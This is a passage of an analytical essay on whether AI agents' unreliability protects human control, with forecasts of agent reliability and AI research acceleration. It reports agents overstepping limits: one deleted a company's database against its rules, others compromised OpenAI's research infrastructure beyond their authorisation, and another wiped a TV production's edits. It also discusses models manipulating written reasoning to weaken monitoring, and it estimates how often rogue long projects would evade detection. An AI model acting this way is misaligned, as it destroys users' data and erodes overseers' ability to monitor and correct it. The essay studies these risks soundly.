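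The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Crane as saying that Cursor's built-in rules and the project's own rules failed at the same time, and reports an estimated loss of three months of data. Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken. This list, which press reports called a confession, shows only that the model could recite the rules, and a model that can do so may still break them. Crane had a dispute with the companies involved and had contacted lawyers, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the basic facts are not in much doubt.

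As with retries, the chance of an accident adds up over many sessions. If an agent makes a destructive error in one session out of 10,000, and a firm runs 100 sessions a day, the chance of at least one such error within a year is 97%. Nobody can intervene within nine seconds, so the useful protections are those set up beforehand, such as backups that the agent cannot delete.

### Acting without authority

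OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone well beyond what anyone had authorised and compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, and that it paused some of its training in response. Over roughly the same months, the company's researchers still had to step in to help agents with many longer tasks, though perhaps not with the same models.

An agent can be unreliable at its work and still be able to get past restrictions, because the two depend on different skills. A research task succeeds only if the result meets all of somebody's requirements, and many of those call for judgement, at which agents are weak. Getting past a restriction requires only one gap in it, and the skills involved are mostly technical ones, at which agents are strong. OpenAI had preliminary evidence by 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its safety framework.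 Success rates on office work or research tasks provide very little evidence about that kind of ability, so an agent that produces poor spreadsheets might still be able to get past its employer's access controls.

### Noticed and contained

The best reply for the labour-displacement view is that people noticed these episodes and contained them. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, and Anthropic's staff took back the chief executive's job. OpenAI shut down the affected training service on 20 July and restored it under much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. No agent in these cases kept control of anything once people had decided to stop it. This is evidence for the labour-displacement view, and it fits the retry calculation, in which even an imperfect chance of catching each failure makes a large difference.

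But the reply no longer argues that people stay in control because agents fail. In July, OpenAI's agents had already succeeded by the time the company discovered what they had done, and its ability to notice and respond protected it. That ability doesn't depend on agents being unreliable, and it could weaken even if they remained so.

There are signs that human supervision of agents is weakening. One of the main ways to check on agents is to read the reasoning they write down as they work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", because advanced models can manipulate what they write or complete complex tasks without writing any reasoning.

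The record of known episodes is also a biased sample, because it includes only those that somebody noticed and doesn't show how many went unnoticed. Kahn mentions a second incident involving OpenAI's agents that the company had failed to disclose, so the public record is incomplete even for episodes that somebody noticed.

Noticing a failure quickly also doesn't guarantee that people can contain the harm. Crane soon found out about the deletion, but his customers were still without their reservations. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, along with months of work. The reply is therefore strong for harms that people can reverse, such as an unpaid invoice, but weak for harms that are done before anyone can act.

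It also assumes that people will be willing to stop a useful system. OpenAI was willing in July, even though the shutdown sharply reduced the computing it used for reinforcement learning. In August it restricted Astra again, and the computing allocated to models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the second restriction disrupted the company's work far less than the full drop would have. A company without a substitute would find it harder to keep its best model switched off.

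## How long the limits are likely to last

The limits on agents have moved quickly, so how much protection they offer depends on how long they last. The two calculations below estimate this roughly by extending recent trends. They are illustrations, not forecasts, because they assume that growth continues unchanged.

### Extending two trends

Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, and the benchmark trend has the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, takes log₂(167/27), or 2.6 doublings. If this trend continues, public models would have an even chance of finishing a month-long task after nine to ten months, in September 2027.

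A firm that wants to leave an agent alone for a month needs much better odds than that. Under the half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, an agent's 99% horizon is 1/69 of its 50% horizon. To finish a month's work 99% of the time, the agent would need a 50% horizon of about 11,500 hours, or nearly six working years. Reaching that takes 8.7 doublings, or about 31 months.

The other trend comes from ordinary work at OpenAI, where agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A straight line through those percentages would soon pass 100%, so it is better to extend the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit. They rose from −1.21 to −0.16, or by 0.15 a month. At that pace, agents would reach 80% success (log-odds of 1.39) about 10 months after October and 99% (4.60) about 32 months after.

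| Milestone | If growth halves | If growth is unchanged | If growth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on month-long benchmark tasks | 19 months (June 2028) | 9 to 10 months (September 2027) | 5 months (April 2027) |
| 99% success on month-long benchmark tasks | 63 months (February 2032) | 31 months (mid-2029) | 16 months (March 2028) |
| 80% success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks | 21 months (July 2028) | 10 months (August 2027) | 5 months (March 2027) |
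| 99% success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks | 64 months (early 2032) | 32 months (June 2029) | 16 months (February 2028) |

Both trends would reach a 99% success rate in mid-2029, but this is a coincidence, because the benchmark trend is for tasks that take about a month and the trend in OpenAI's records is for real work that takes about an afternoon. For three-hour tasks, the benchmark trend would reach 99% by October 2027, about 20 months earlier than the trend in OpenAI's records.

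On either trend, agents would take a long time to become reliable. With a constant hazard rate, going from 50% to 99% success takes 6.1 doublings, or 22 months at the current pace, regardless of the task's length. The month-long task would reach 99% after about 31 months with a constant hazard rate, 46 with the Weibull curve used earlier (κ = 0.6), and 42 with a logistic curve that has the same 80% horizon. These differences support Marcus's complaint about the lack of data at 95% and 99%.

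The benchmark also measures tasks by how many hours they would take a newcomer. If a firm means a month of work by an experienced colleague, who could do 5 to 18 times as much in that time, the dates based on the benchmark would be another 8 to 15 months later.

OpenAI's trend rests on two data points, and extending it far enough leads to implausible results. Success on its four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, a faster rise in log-odds than on the shorter tasks. If both trends continued, agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones from about the end of 2027. Success rates may also have a ceiling. If 5% of requests are too vague for anyone to satisfy, no agent will succeed at 99% of requests unless it learns to ask what people meant.

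### Why growth could speed up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most important reason to think that change could come sooner. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing and spending. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

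That figure relies partly on models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's previous estimate, which left out the newest models, was 1.7 times. The blogger thezvi points out that, based on public models alone, one can still argue that progress has continued at its old pace except for a single jump with Mythos.

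The 3.6-month doubling time describes public models, but companies may have more capable models they haven't released. If Anthropic's unreleased models were four months ahead, for example, the company would have an agent with a month-long horizon in five or six months instead of nine or ten.

The cause of the acceleration matters even more than its size. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In that case better models help to produce the next ones sooner, and the doubling time itself could shrink. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An agent would then reach 99% on month-long tasks after 22 months instead of 31. (The same assumption implies infinitely many doublings within 36 months, so it has to fail at some point, but it could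 hold long enough to produce a dependable agent.)

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. An AI's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the algorithmic improvements that get more from the same compute. If training compute hasn't started growing faster, those improvements must come two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so this speedup requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Researchers who work faster also run out of easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is about ten times as much.

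Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of about 12 times in informal Slack polls, which is similar to Cotra's estimate. The match is encouraging, but METR treats the poll answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person working faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

METR also looked for anything likely to stop further progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas, and found no significant obstacle. Its researchers were not confident about this because their view changed several times as they learned more.

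Outsiders can check very little of the case because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would have shown other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full.

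The published test scores can be read in more than one way. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports an objection from Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR did not rely mainly on those scores. That is true, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see. From the public evidence, a speed-up of between 1.4 and 2 times seems likely.

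Some close observers' forecasts were also too low. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

These forecasting errors concern the speed of AI research, so they are much weaker evidence about when agents will be dependable at office work. Forecasters can also overcorrect for past mistakes. By March, Cotra thought the January forecast of a 24-hour record horizon was much too conservative, but the latest figure is only 27 hours.

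### Why growth could slow down

METR's doubling applies to tasks that software or another model can grade. AP reports that METR warns the doubling may overstate the acceleration, because messy work may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test where models have no outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because companies haven't aimed their recent training at that kind of test, although there is too little older data to be sure.

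Slow feedback could hold back the skills that agents lack. If it takes a year to learn whether a research direction was any good, only two full rounds of feedback fit between late 2026 and mid-2029. Companies can look for shortcuts, such as training a model to predict the verdicts of experienced researchers. That would be useful, but the model would learn what those researchers approve of, and they can be wrong.

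Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy, and Naam argues that the length of task that agents at OpenAI finish 80% of the time has grown far more slowly than the benchmark would suggest. Reinforcement learning on tasks with clear answers might keep raising the 50% horizon for years while the last few percentage points of reliability improve more slowly. The projected dates for 99% reliability are the most vulnerable to this lag, because they rest on the assumption that the horizons at all success rates grow together.

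Marcus believes that much of the recent progress came from adding tools to models, such as programs that run code and verify answers, rather than from making the models larger. If so, some of that progress may be hard to repeat, because a firm can add a code checker only once. But the firm can keep improving the checker, and the million-step experiment showed that careful engineering can get a lot out of a weak model.

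Computing and money may set a firmer limit. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing and could no longer grow faster than the rest. The slowdown had not arrived by November, but it could still come in 2027.

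Economists have also questioned how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. According to Naam, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and they leave open how much AI contributed. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but the computing used to run experiments can grow separately.

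Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes up this point using a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI doubles the value of researchers' labour and the company doubles its computing for experiments to keep up, progress doubles. Doubling the labour alone would have made progress 46% faster, so AI would account for less than half of the gain. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion for Anthropic, putting AI's share below 50% instead of METR's 80%. The result also weakens Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in labour, which assumes that computing has kept to its old trend.

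Tadepalli accepts that the acceleration is real. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli tested it against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced. The dispute is over whether the acceleration can sustain itself. If it depends on ever more computing for experiments, it will last as long as investors pay for the chips and suppliers can deliver them, but it needs less money and fewer chips if it comes from better models. These causes are hard to separate because a company has more reason to buy computing once its AI can use it.

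Exponential growth in computing requires exponential growth in spending. Anthropic does not currently look short of money, and Newsroom America describes its November stock market listing as a blockbuster, but a listing can fund only a limited number of doublings in computing. Neither calculation above includes a spending limit, so if one arrives before mid-2029, the column for slower growth is a better guide than the middle one.

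Companies could also choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in a 12 September essay. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. In an investigation that ended about seven weeks later, METR still found progress at double the old rate. A voluntary slowdown might not show up in the figures for some months, and there is no evidence yet that one is happening.

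### What forecasters expect

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, agents can handle software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks by more than a hundredfold, and says that the project's leaders have since updated their forecasts but still project runaway progress fairly soon. However, the scenario now looks slightly slow on research speed. In it, AI does not double the pace of research until early 2027, but if METR is right, that had happened at Anthropic by October 2026.

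AI research doesn't need dependable agents, so their unreliability doesn't guarantee that research will stay slow. A researcher who asks an agent to try ten ideas and keeps the one that works can get a lot from an agent that fails nine times. A forecast that is wrong about how dependable agents are can therefore still be right about how fast AI research goes.

METR's findings led several forecasters to expect faster change. Greenblatt said the report made him think superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was considerably more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris now puts the chance of companies building it within a year at about one in three. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which acceleration compounds, also gives about a year. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research its AI leads. He projected that AI would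 lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

These forecasts depend heavily on compounding and on evidence from tasks that are easy to grade. They also come from a fairly small group who read and cite one another (Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling), so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Still, several of them had publicly expected less progress and changed their minds in an uncomfortable direction.

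OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. It says it is making strong progress but gives no probability of meeting the target. If its trend on two-to-four-hour tasks continued unchanged, agents would by then complete about 92% of them without help. On the benchmark trend, they would have an even chance of completing tasks of about 590 hours, but a 99% chance only on tasks of eight or nine hours. OpenAI could therefore meet its target with a researcher that still needs help quite often. The company says its reporting does not mean that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

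Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for reliable agents. In July, Narayanan still expected economic effects to be slow unless something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. In November, Kapoor said that understanding open-ended work more fully will take much more research. METR's findings about Anthropic come closest so far to the exception Narayanan allowed for, but they fall short of it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

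Nobody in this dispute has good data on when agents will become dependable at work that needs judgement. It is reasonable to expect agents to succeed at month-long programming tasks about half the time by sometime in 2027 or 2028. It is very uncertain when they will succeed 99% of the time, which could be in 2028 or not until well into the 2030s.

### How reliable an agent has to be

The view that unreliability protects human control needed four things to be true, and greater reliability affects each of them differently.

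The agent needed people to start and steer the work. Even a perfect success rate on assigned tasks would not remove this need, because the agent might still choose the wrong tasks. The relevant measure is how often it chooses as well as a person would. Suppose a bookkeeper who directs the agent chooses the right next task 98% of the time and spends 15 minutes choosing and explaining it, and a wrong choice wastes ten hours. Her 15 minutes are 2.5% of ten hours, so her direction saves time only while the agent would choose correctly less than 95.5% of the time.

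Agents seem far from being able to decide what to work on next in research, where METR's staff judged none of the models' proposed evaluations useful. There is no series of measurements to extrapolate from, so nobody can say whether agents will take one year or ten to reach that point. They could reach it much earlier in routine work, since choosing which invoice to chase next takes little judgement.

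The view also depended on long projects failing before they produced anything nobody had asked for. If the benchmark trend continues and the hazard rate is constant, an agent's 50% horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) would reach about 300 hours in December 2027, giving it a one in ten chance of finishing a 1,000-hour project. The horizon would reach 1,000 hours in mid-2028, raising that chance to one in two. Even a one in ten chance is worrying if failed attempts have no consequences for the agent.

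Those dates assume that nobody tries to stop the agent. If people notice 2% of steps and stop the agent when they do, even an agent that never makes a mistake would complete 200 steps only 1.8% of the time. For it to have an even chance, people would have to notice fewer than about one step in 290. Greater reliability would therefore remove only one of the two obstacles to such a project. The other is being caught, which depends on how well people monitor agents and how well agents can hide what they do.

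Next, checking had to take less time than delegating saved. A better agent satisfies this more easily, since there is less to repair. But skipping the check saves more time still, so there is a limited range of success rates in which a firm that counts only hours will both use an agent and check its work. The range runs from

(B + C)/H to 1 − C/E

where B, C and H are again the times for briefing, for checking and for doing the job by hand, and E is the extra time lost when an error gets through. For the bookkeeper, with 15 minutes of briefing, an hour of checking, a three-hour job and ten hours lost per missed error, the range is 42% to 90%. OpenAI's trend would carry three-hour research tasks past 90% in early 2028.

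A firm could widen that range by making checks faster. If the agent listed the payments it had matched to each invoice, and the check took ten minutes instead of an hour, checking would be worthwhile until the agent succeeded more than 98% of the time.

The last requirement was that people notice failures, and they get less practice at this as failures become rarer. If the bookkeeper's agent gets 99% of months right, she will wait more than eight years, on average, for the next bad one. A firm that checks one in 20 of the same agent's results will see, on average, one failure for every 2,000 results the agent produces. With so few errors to examine, the firm would struggle to tell whether they were harmless slips or something worse.

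The amount of work can also grow faster than the failure rate falls. Agent work per researcher at OpenAI rose 11-fold between May and October, while agents' failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77% to 54% between March and October. If those figures held across all the work, each researcher would have had nearly eight times as many failures to notice. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time produces as many failures as one that always fails if it does 20 times as much work. People stop noticing failures when there are too many to look for in the time available, or when failures become so rare that looking seems pointless, so this doesn't happen at any single success rate.

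These thresholds are all below the 99% that projections tend to focus on. The bookkeeper would stop checking at 90% and could stop steering at about 95%, and an agent that keeps trying might manage a long project with a success rate of 10%. So unreliability could lose much of its protective effect while agents still make many mistakes.

### People kept in charge by choice or law

All of this concerns people who stay involved because the work would fail without them. Others, such as the bookkeeper who must approve every reminder, stay involved because someone decided they should, and they lose that power if an employer changes the rule. The labour-displacement view is mistaken when it assumes that being needed for the work guarantees people this power.

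Keeping people in charge slows work down proportionally more as agents improve. Suppose a job takes ten hours by hand and a person needs one hour to review and approve the result. With an agent that works twice as fast as a person, the whole job takes six hours, and dropping the approval would save a sixth of the time. With an agent that works a hundred times as fast as a person, the job takes an hour and six minutes, nearly all of it approval. A competitor that dropped the approval would then finish 11 times as fast. Approval goes from a small delay to the main thing slowing the firm down, while the agent's good record makes it look unnecessary.

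Anthropic's safety policy provides an early test by setting a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

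In August Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the twofold threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, so close to two that whether the models crossed the threshold depends on details of the method. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating the implications.

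The company deserves credit for setting a limit, inviting outsiders to check it and admitting that it had crossed it. But the company chose that limit itself, measured its own progress against it and will decide what happens next. Because it has just sold shares to the public, it has strong reasons to avoid a slow course. McCandlish has promised new steps on safety and security.

A law could require every AI developer to keep human approval, so that no firm gained by dropping it. OpenAI wants a weaker law requiring AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. People would then learn when their involvement was shrinking, but companies would not have to keep them involved. AP reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.
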